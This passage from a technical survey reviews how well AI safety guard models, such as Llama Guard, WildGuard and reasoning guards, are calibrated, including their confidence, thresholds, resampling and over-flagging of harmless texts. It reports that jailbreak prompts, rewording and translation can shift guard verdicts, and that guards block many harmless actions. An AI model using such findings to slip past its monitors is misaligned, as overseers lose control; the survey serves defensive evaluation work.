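The twelfth dataset contains prompts that attackers designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and the chatbots' responses. ECE on the prompts ranged from 35% for WildGuard to 69% for Llama Guard. It was generally lower on the responses, between 12% and 31%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacks change the prompts more than they change the responses.

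WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% came with an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe prompts that the guard flags, and $E$ is the number of errors of both kinds. At an F1 of 0.928, $E$ is 15.5% of $TP$, so at most 13.4% of verdicts can be wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 1. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from underconfidence, although the usual fault is overconfidence. WildGuard labeled most of these prompts correctly, but often with low confidence, so an operator who blocks only at a probability of 0.9 or higher could miss many unsafe prompts that the guard labels correctly.

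Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. HarmBench-Mistral had an ECE of 3% on responses from Qwen and 30% on responses from Solar. Llama Guard, trained on responses from Llama models, had an ECE of 11% on Llama 2's responses and 49% on Solar's. These subsets contain only 33 to 69 responses each, which inflates the ECE. A perfectly calibrated guard whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would show an ECE of about 12% on 60 responses by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but many of the smaller ones could be noise.

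A guard's judgment of a response can also depend too much on the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a response that consisted of a single space. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. The probability therefore partly reflects the guard's judgment of the prompt, and an operator would be wrong to read it only as confidence about the response.

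### Stretching or shifting the score

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the probabilities without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the logit difference $\Delta$ by $T$, whereas contextual calibration shifts it:

$$\Delta_{\text{contextual}} = \Delta - \Delta_{\text{blank}}$$

To get $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$, the developer gives the guard an input with no content, here a single space. The method assumes that an unbiased guard would assign both labels equal probability for this input, so it treats any difference between them as bias and subtracts it from every score. This assumption is doubtful for a guard because a blank prompt is safe.

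Like temperature scaling, contextual calibration keeps the order of the scores, so it does not improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate. But it can change verdicts. For example, WildGuard gave the blank prompt an unsafe probability of 0.5%, so after the correction, any prompt that originally scored above 0.5% counts as unsafe.

This shift explains much of where the method helped. The table compares the method's effect on the adversarial prompts, presumably nearly all unsafe, with its effect on the mostly safe OpenAI set.

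| Guard | Unsafe probability of a blank prompt | ECE on adversarial prompts (%) | ECE on the OpenAI set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 69.3 → 58.7 | 9.0 → 14.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 59.6 → 35.0 | 13.7 → 39.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 46.2 → 36.3 | 13.9 → 28.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.6% | 40.4 → 54.5 | 30.2 → 15.6 |
| Aegis Permissive | 46.9% | 54.4 → 52.5 | 15.7 → 17.6 |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 34.9 → 26.2 | 33.8 → 58.7 |

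For five guards, the shift towards "unsafe" lowered the ECE on the adversarial prompts and raised it on the OpenAI set. Aegis Defensive was the only guard that rated the blank prompt as more likely unsafe than safe, so its scores shifted towards "safe", which raised its ECE on the adversarial prompts and lowered it on the OpenAI set. Contextual calibration therefore worked largely like a change of threshold.

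Over the seven ordinary prompt sets, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Two of those sets contain only unsafe prompts, which favours methods that shift predictions towards "unsafe". Results for a service whose users mostly send harmless prompts will probably be closer to those on the OpenAI set. When the guards judged responses, the method raised the average ECE for seven of the nine, including MD-Judge, whose average rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

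Temperature scaling worked better on responses. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other data. The average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. On the six prompt sets other than XSTest, the average ECE fell by less than a point for three guards and rose by up to a point for the other three.

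Both methods require access to the guard's logits. Temperature scaling also requires labelled examples, preferably from the traffic the guard will receive. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training data reduced the ECE on the WildGuardMix tests more than one fitted on XSTest did. Contextual calibration requires no labels, but it does require access to the guard's instructions and one extra pass with a blank input.

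A third method, batch calibration, replaces the blank input with the average over a batch of unlabelled inputs. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards, probably because it pushes the verdicts towards an equal split between safe and unsafe, even when nearly all the inputs belong to one class.

### Scoring the text instead of the label

Newer guards are often better calibrated, and one of them computes its probability in a different way. LLaDA-Guard, the guard introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides some words of the text under judgment and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference:

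$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The second formula assumes safe and unsafe texts are equally common. It has the same form as an ordinary guard's formula, with $s$ in place of the logit difference. But an ordinary guard learns to predict only one word, so it can rely on a few suspicious phrases, while LLaDA-Guard has to predict every word it hides.

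The table compares it with four ordinary guards, averaged over seven datasets that the developers did not use to train LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

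Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941 versus 0.927), but it made substantially more errors with confidence above 90%. In a system that sends only uncertain cases to a human, these errors do the most harm because nobody reviews them. Llama Guard 4's high negative log-likelihood suggests that it gave some wrong verdicts with near certainty, which its ECE alone would not reveal.

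LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is less secure because it comes from one dataset, BeaverTails. Without that dataset, Llama Guard 3 would have the lower average ECE. *Safety Reconstructed* also tests the LLaDA-Guard weights with an ordinary one-word verdict, but it compares the two versions only on ranking and F1. It is therefore unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the new scoring method.

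The new score reduced the influence of the prompt on verdicts about responses. When the researchers attached the same safe response to an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one, the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging responses, so developers may be able to fix this problem without a new kind of model.

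LLaDA-Guard is also an exception to the rule that repeated runs add nothing to a direct verdict, because each run hides a different random set of words and produces a different score. Averaging over several runs consistently lowered the ECE on a validation set. The standard setting uses three random sets for each of the two labels, so one verdict takes six passes.

### The same case in another format

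Many guards are trained on prompts and responses but then used to judge other formats, such as the log of an agent's actions. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log.

Part of the training adjusts the guard's confidence to its reliability across formats. Let $c$ be the confidence of the verdict on one format, and let $r$ be the average probability that the guard gives to the correct label on the other formats of the same case. The penalty is

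$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2$$

The two $\delta$ margins allow small gaps. If the guard is 95% confident about an agent's log but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other formats, the first term pushes its confidence down. The developers make $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ larger than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ because a human can review a low-confidence verdict but might never see a confident mistake.

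They then measured ECE on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agent logs, and in the other two, the guard must apply rules that come with the input.

| Version of the 0.6B guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Retrained without the confidence penalty | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| With temperature scaling instead | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
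| With contextual calibration instead | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| UniGuard | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The penalty helped more than either correction applied after training. It uses agreement across several versions of an input, much as resampling does, but only during training, so the guard still needs only one pass in use. The result may not extend to real agents, because a language model wrote the training logs, which may be simpler than real ones.

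These figures cannot be compared with those in *Safety Reconstructed*. For the original 0.6B Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI moderation set, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.045, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 0.288. The two evaluations may have used different modes, since *Safety Reconstructed* used the model's "strict" setting. An operator should therefore measure calibration in the exact configuration the service will use.

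### A second model that looks for errors

Some commercial guards return only a verdict, so there is no probability to correct. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct from the text and the verdict alone. To test the estimators under distribution shift, they trained each one on twelve datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this with each dataset as the test set.

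Three open-weight guards stood in for closed ones. Two answer directly, and the third, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, reasons first. The guards were right on 58% to 69% of the cases. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.206, came from an estimator based on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, applied to GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The lowest values for the two direct guards were 0.216 and 0.223. The estimators helped, since assuming that every verdict is correct would give an ECE of 0.31 to 0.42. But even the best estimators' scores differed from the guards' actual accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average, which is too much to treat the scores as probabilities.

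Ranking was better, though not uniformly. The Phi-4 estimators had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78, while the weakest estimator reached only 0.55. To keep errors to at most 10% of accepted verdicts, an operator using the best estimator for each guard could accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts and would have to send the rest elsewhere.

With two labels, predicting whether a verdict is correct amounts to predicting the correct label, so CorrectGuard's estimator is in effect a second guard. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 predicted whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct with 84% accuracy, while Granite Guardian was right in 58% of cases. Reversing every verdict GPT-5.4 predicted was wrong would produce a guard with 84% accuracy. The main comparison leaves out the guards' own token probabilities, so it cannot show whether a second model finds errors better than those probabilities do. This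 matters to an operator who can read the logits, because a 14-billion-parameter estimator takes far more compute than the 2-billion-parameter guard it checks.

### Rewording as a form of resampling

An operator who wants to resample a one-word verdict has to change the input. Weng and colleagues found a link between varying scores and mistakes, which suggests that rewording the input might reveal errors, but they tested general models, not dedicated guards.

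*Guarding the Meaning* measured how rewording replies affected six guards. A small language model paraphrased each reply and then checked whether the meaning was the same. The table groups the original replies by the guard's safety score and shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

| Guard | Score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Score in between | Score of 0.75 or more (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
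| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

A high safety score predicted a stable verdict, so rewording would add little in those cases. Confident "unsafe" verdicts were much less stable. If the unstable ones are more often wrong, rewording could help an operator find false alarms that token probability misses.

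Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. Of the benchmark sentence pairs that the checking model accepted, human raters judged only 64% to be close in meaning. Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, but a person might also find the second sentence more innocent. Language models may also soften offensive text when they paraphrase it. The percentages for "unsafe" verdicts may be based on very few replies, since 75% could be three out of four.

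Stable verdicts are not necessarily well calibrated. The researchers trained the guards to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a reply. The larger Llama Guard 3 and the larger Granite Guardian both changed their verdicts less often after this training, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for Llama Guard 3 and rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for Granite Guardian.

Rewording also can't reveal an error that a guard makes under every wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English without changing the action. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models acting as guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a change in spacing did. For guards built for the task, the difference was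 up to 3.5 points.

One of the general models, Qwen 3.8 27B, blocked 35% of the 868 harmless actions and missed none of the 352 harmful ones, so it made about 300 errors. The six rewordings together changed at most about 50 of its verdicts. Even if all of those were errors, more than 80% of its errors got the same verdict under all seven wordings. Rewording the action itself might have had a larger effect. These guards fill in three fields for each verdict, so the result may not apply exactly to a guard that answers in one word.

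Translating the request changed more verdicts than changing the spacing. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when the spacing changed. Translation can also push verdicts in one direction. The share of harmless actions that Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked rose by 4.7 percentage points when the requests were in German. Disagreement between languages could therefore mean that the guard handles one language badly rather than that the case is difficult.

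*ProbGuard* (2026) resamples the text being judged. It estimates the risk of an unfinished reply by sampling different continuations and measuring how often they are unsafe, then trains a guard to predict this risk from the chatbot's own token probabilities. The guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than that of the best existing guard in the comparison. Unlike agreement between verdicts, this method measures uncertainty about what the chatbot will write next.

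A search found no studies comparing agreement across rewordings with a guard's token probability. Such a study would need human-checked paraphrases and should test the average probability across wordings as well as the vote share. Ten rewordings have to be written and then take ten passes to run. To justify the extra work, they would have to catch errors that a single pass misses at the same false-positive rate.

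## Guard models that reason before the verdict

Some guard models write a reasoning chain before their verdict. For the locked car prompt, the chain might discuss whether the user is a thief or a driver who has lost a key, and then conclude "unsafe". Developers hope the reasoning makes verdicts more accurate, and an operator can read it as an explanation. But once the chain states a conclusion, the verdict token is easy to predict, so its probability may no longer help identify wrong verdicts.

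### Recall at strict thresholds

At Apple, Chegini and colleagues ran each model with and without a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Nine of their test sets contain safe and unsafe prompts or responses. Another six test hallucination detection, where the model checks whether a supplied document supports an answer.

The researchers used three kinds of model. Standard Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models reasoned only when the prompt asked for it. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B reason by default, so the researchers switched this off by giving them an empty reasoning section. The fine-tuned models were two Lynx hallucination detectors and a Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained on GuardReasoner, a set of about 127,000 safety examples with written chains of reasoning. The table shows the results for this last model, averaged over the nine safety sets.

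| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning made the model more accurate at the default threshold of 0.5, where it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Raising the threshold until the model flags only 1% of safe texts also eliminates most of the correct detections. On the XSTest responses, recall with reasoning fell from 97.4% at the default threshold to zero at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, the model still caught 78.2% of unsafe responses at that limit.

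The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees.

| Model and task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, safety | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled), safety | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |
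| Lynx 8B, hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |

Across all 19 combinations of model and task, reasoning lowered the average recall at 1% every time. It raised accuracy in 16 of them.

### Confidence along the chain

To find out where the certainty comes from, Chegini and colleagues cut each reasoning chain off after every token, added the opening of the label field, and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, that probability went from 9% to 99% in the standard Llama 3 8B. The average over all false alarms also climbed steadily towards certainty in both tasks.

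Selection explains part of that climb. The average covers only chains that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict, so any chain that began below 50% had to rise. But an "unsafe" verdict only requires a final probability above 50%, so selection alone doesn't explain why these chains ended close to 100%.

Reasoning also reduced false alarms. The same Llama model flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. Its overall accuracy still fell, so it must have missed more unsafe texts. The remaining false alarms had scores as high as those of correct verdicts, and no threshold separates the two.

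Fine-tuning made the problem much worse. The standard Llama 3 8B lost 2 points of recall at the 1% limit when it reasoned, while the fine-tuned version lost 26. One likely reason is that the training examples pair each reasoning chain with the correct label, so the model learns that the label almost always follows from the chain. In use, the model writes its own chains, and when one is wrong, it still almost always gives the label that follows from it. Chegini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

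In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that saturation after reasoning also occurs outside guard models, in models that answer questions about images. They call it implicit answer conditioning. In their example, a model's confidence in a wrong answer of 3 inches rises sharply as the model settles on that answer in its reasoning. Longer reasoning chains had lower confidence on average, so length alone does not cause the effect.

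Training also seems to matter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a comparison on scientific questions, reports that token scores collapsed to the extremes in gpt-oss and Magistral, but less so in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The paper suggests that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options in their reasoning chains, which may keep some probability on the alternatives. These are observations of existing models, and nobody varied the training to test whether it causes the difference.

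### When reasoning wins at a strict threshold

Reasoning helped on CovidQA, a hallucination test about COVID-19 research. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues link this result to the low false alarm rate, which was 2.4% at the default threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much this rate matters. Suppose that the scores of flagged texts are useless, so that raising the threshold removes false alarms and correct catches in equal proportion. The recall at a limit $\alpha$ is then

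$$\text{recall at } \alpha \approx \text{default recall} \times \frac{\alpha}{\text{default false-positive rate}}$$

This gives 92.0% × 1/2.4, or 38%, for QwQ-32B on CovidQA and 76.9% × 1/15.3, or 5%, for the fine-tuned safety model. The measured values of 70.6% and 13.8% are higher, so the scores carry some information, but most of the gap between the two cases would exist without them.

Lynx 8B fits this account. With reasoning, it flagged 4.2% of supported answers on CovidQA by default. At a 1% false-positive limit, it did worse with reasoning than without (57.4% compared with 68.8%), but at a 3% limit it did much better (93.6% compared with 75.0%). An operator can therefore compare a reasoning guard's default false-positive rate with a strict limit to get a first idea of whether the guard will suit it.

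### Stated confidence and stricter instructions

A reasoning model can also output its confidence as a number, which might avoid the problem of saturated verdict-token probabilities. The table shows QwQ-32B's average recall across the safety sets at a 1% false positive rate, when prompted for both a label and a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
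| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Chegini and colleagues' conclusion that token probability is much better than stated confidence holds mainly for direct answers. With reasoning, the two differ by about a point. Stated confidence did better on three of the nine sets, including OpenAI's moderation set (29.0% compared with 6.7%), but caught nothing on four others. The two scores mostly rank texts in the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 when the model reasoned, so ties are a likely cause of the zeros.

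The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Under the ordinary safety prompt, token probability after reasoning had a recall of 8.1%, about half of the 16.8% it reached when the prompt also asked for a confidence figure. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answers remained better overall, but an operator committed to a reasoning guard can try such an instruction with very little effort.

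### Averaging the two modes

A more systematic remedy is to run the guard in both modes and average the two probabilities. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit to 79.2%, higher than in either mode alone.

Saturation makes it easy to see how the average works. Let $d$ be the unsafe probability from the direct answer, and suppose that the score after the chain is always 0 or 1. If the chain ends in "safe", the average is $d/2$, which is never above 0.5. If it ends in "unsafe", the average is $(1+d)/2$. With a threshold $t$ above 0.5, the guard flags a text only if

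$$\text{the chain ends in "unsafe"} \quad\text{and}\quad d > 2t - 1$$

For the average to exceed a threshold of 0.9, the direct probability must exceed 0.8. The chain therefore removes some false alarms, and the direct probability ranks cases whose saturated scores after the chain are nearly identical. In the locked car example, the direct probability is 0.73. If the chain ends at 0.99, the average is 0.86, and if it ends at 0.02, the average is 0.375.

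Chegini and colleagues say the average consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their results for standard models on the safety sets are more mixed.

| Model | Recall at 1%: direct / reasoning / average | Accuracy: direct / reasoning / average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7 / 3.5 / 20.0 | 54.5 / 65.8 / 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8 / 29.5 / 31.9 | 80.0 / 77.7 / 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5 / 21.7 / 34.3 | 78.6 / 78.9 / 79.2 |
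| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6 / 30.4 / 33.9 | 79.4 / 81.9 / 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1 / 24.1 / 33.0 | 80.5 / 81.8 / 82.2 |

Recall with the average was lower than with direct answers for two of the five models and at most 1.3 points higher for the other three. The average is more useful for a guard that already writes a chain, because it needs only one more short pass and raises recall substantially for most of these models. A guard that answers directly would have to start generating chains to gain about one point.

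### Votes that hardly vary

Averaging token probabilities over several chains of reasoning adds little when each chain already determines its verdict, as the variance calculation showed. Voting can still help if different chains reach different verdicts. On Welch and colleagues' image questions, agreement across ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones when the models reasoned, often better than it did without reasoning.

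A guard's verdicts may vary much less. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons about text and images. After the reasoning chain, 99.8% of its verdict scores were at 0 or 1. Na also sampled five chains per input at a moderate temperature. Two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

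These rates limit how many errors resampling can expose. With two labels, two chains disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong verdicts and $\phi$ is the share of disagreements, the chance that a second chain repeats a mistake is

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = 1 - \frac{\phi}{2e}$$

Na does not give the reasoning guard's error rate, but a direct guard with a similar F1 score was wrong on 15.3% of text cases and 20.1% of image cases. If the reasoning guard had the same rates, a second chain would repeat the mistake 92% of the time on text and 81% on images.

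Strict thresholds are harder still. Suppose that a guard flags 15% of safe texts, like the fine-tuned model above, and that two chains disagree on 2.5% of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a chain flags a given safe text. Then $\mathbb{E}[p] = 0.15$, and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is half the disagreement rate, or 0.0125. Ten votes are unanimous for "unsafe" with probability $p^{10}$, and

$$p - p^{10} = p(1-p)(1 + p + \dots + p^8) \le 9\,p(1-p)$$

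so

$$\mathbb{E}[p^{10}] \ge 0.15 - 9 \times 0.0125 = 0.0375$$

At least 3.75% of safe texts therefore receive ten "unsafe" votes out of ten. An operator who allows false alarms on at most 1% of safe texts could not flag even the unanimous cases. The real share is probably well above 3.75%, because it could be close to that minimum only if most disagreements came from texts that nearly always get the same verdict.

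Rounding can make saturation look worse than it is. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1 if the software stores the probability in that format. An operator who records the difference between the two logits at higher precision might recover some order among the scores, but in the tests at Apple that order separated right verdicts from wrong ones poorly.

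Larger models may vary more. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests majority voting over repeated verdicts from a guard for decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members vote on proposals that software then executes. The guard looks for proposals whose code does something other than what the description promises. It reasons through each of 144 labelled proposals one, three, five or seven times and takes the majority verdict.

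| Passes | Recall | F1 | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 0.812 | $0.016 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.843 | $0.048 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.839 | $0.080 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 0.835 | $0.112 |

The whole gain in recall comes from two borderline malicious proposals that a single pass missed. The published figures imply that the set has 44 malicious and 100 harmless proposals, and that the guard flagged about 16 of the harmless ones whether it used one pass or seven. These false alarms are the obstacle when the false-positive rate must stay low. Blocking a proposal only when all seven passes flag it might reduce them, but *Mind the Gap* reports only majority votes and does not give recall at a fixed low false-positive rate.

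### Removing only the chain

A chain can be useful even when verdicts are stable, because every chain could carry out the same helpful steps. A better test is to train two copies of a model on the same data, one with chains and one without. Na (2026) did this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, using the GuardReasoner examples and three training runs per setting. The scores below are F1 averaged over three tasks: harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

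| Base model | Trained with chains | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 72.97 | 80.02 |

The reasoning chain made no difference for Llama and made results worse for T5. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, because a model of that type may accumulate errors as its own output is fed back as input.

This seems to conflict with the Apple study, where reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by almost 4 points. Training probably explains the difference. Chegini and colleagues describe one training run on examples with reasoning chains, and appear to have switched reasoning off only at test time. That would put direct answers at a disadvantage, because the model had learned to answer after a chain, whereas Na's label-only model was trained to answer directly. Such a disadvantage would make the higher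 recall of direct answers in the Apple study even more striking.

Na also looked for signs that the model settles its verdict before it writes the reasoning chain. A probe trained on the model's activations at the verdict gave a confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67 both there and near the start of the chain. A majority vote over resampled chains changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. The steady 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the rise from 9% to 99% in the Apple study, but the two teams measured different things in different models, and Na's model was a trained guard.

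Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) report a similar result for chatbots in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They used activations at the first token of the reasoning chain to predict whether four open-weight reasoning models would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once the first fifth of the chain was fixed, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. These models have up to about 20 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to very small models, though a chatbot's decision to refuse is a different task from a guard's verdict.

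If the reasoning chain doesn't improve accuracy, the extra time and tokens are hard to justify. GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds and wrote about 238 tokens per verdict. On the same graphics card, Na's ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict directly, took 68 milliseconds. It was also slightly better at detecting harmful responses, with an F1 of 77.3 compared with 76.6. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. When it abstained on the half of cases it was least confident about, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the remaining cases.

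That speed lets ResponseGuard check a chatbot's answer after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, but at the same threshold it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, a rate few services would accept.

Na's text-only guard, LeanGuard, is even smaller, at 395 million parameters. It uses about a hundredth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and had a similar F1 (82.9 compared with 82.1). At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so LeanGuard's lack of a reasoning chain may account for only part of that difference.

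ResponseGuard and LeanGuard come from the same author, who compared them with small reasoning guards from a single family, on largely the same benchmarks. The findings on saturation agree with the Apple study. The claim that reasoning chains add no accuracy has less support, and bigger guards could well benefit more from them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists F1 scores of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat for the company's 20-billion-parameter reasoning guard. The 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 69.8% and 73.9% in Na's tests, though the scoring may differ. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter version did no better than the 20-billion-parameter one on either set. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its reasoning guards.

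### What a chain can add

In Na's tests, a reasoning guard did better most clearly on prompts with images. GuardReasoner-VL had an F1 of 78.7 on harmful prompts, compared with 75.9 for ResponseGuard. The gap was a point on text prompts alone and 5.4 points on a set of harmful images (70.9 compared with 65.5).

Na doubts that the chain is responsible. At the moment of the verdict, GuardReasoner-VL places only 6% of its attention on the image, while an even spread would give 47%. Na suspects the image encoders, which neither guard's developers retrained. But a shared weakness cannot explain why one guard did better. The encoders may differ in quality, or the chain may have described the image early on, so the model no longer had to attend to it. Telling these explanations apart would require a version of GuardReasoner-VL trained without chains.

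Ambiguous intent is another plausible case. A single reasoning chain about the locked car may start with the thief and never cover the driver. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a guard, Arbiter, to argue for both the safe and the unsafe reading before it decides. One chain then includes some of the variety that resampling would otherwise have to find by chance. This alone does not prevent saturation, since the chain still ends in a conclusion.

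Reasoning might also help a guard apply an unfamiliar policy, but the evidence is mixed. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard can run with reasoning on or off. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 for both modes under custom policies in nine areas. Reasoning raised the score in five areas and lowered it in three. The largest gain was for a game (0.72 to 0.83) and the largest loss was for film (0.86 to 0.73). The average over all nine was 0.848 without reasoning and 0.847 with it. An operator would have to test each policy separately to find out whether reasoning helps.

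Explanations may be needed whether or not reasoning makes a guard more accurate. OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* recommends a reasoning guard when labelled examples are scarce, the subject is nuanced, and explainable labels matter more than speed. A moderator handling an appeal can use a written reason even if it did not influence the verdict, but in that case the reason may misrepresent why the guard blocked the text.

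*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation afterwards only if someone asks for one. Operators can set a threshold on the verdict's probability. The explanation cannot inflate that probability because the guard writes it after the verdict.

*SafeLens* (2026), a guard for videos, uses a fast model to judge every video and passes those it is unsure about to a slower model that reasons. This works only if the fast model's direct probability is a reliable measure of confidence, and its ECE on the validation set was 0.054. The reasoning has to improve only the verdicts that the fast model would often get wrong.

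Other developers try to keep the reasoning without writing it out. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written chain with a few internal steps, which cuts reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) adds 32 special tokens to the input: eight for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe reading and sixteen for comparing them. The guard processes all of them in a single pass. As with other direct verdicts, resampling adds no information if the pass involves no random draw. The guard's token probability could still saturate, since the hidden steps may settle the verdict as firmly as written ones. Comparing its recall at a 1% false-positive rate with that of a copy trained on labels alone would show whether this happens.

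## Refusals that change from one sample to the next

Repeated sampling directly measures how often a chatbot refuses a prompt. For example, it might show that a chatbot declines the locked car question in 70% of conversations. For a guard, agreement between runs is only a clue to accuracy, because the runs can all agree on a wrong verdict.

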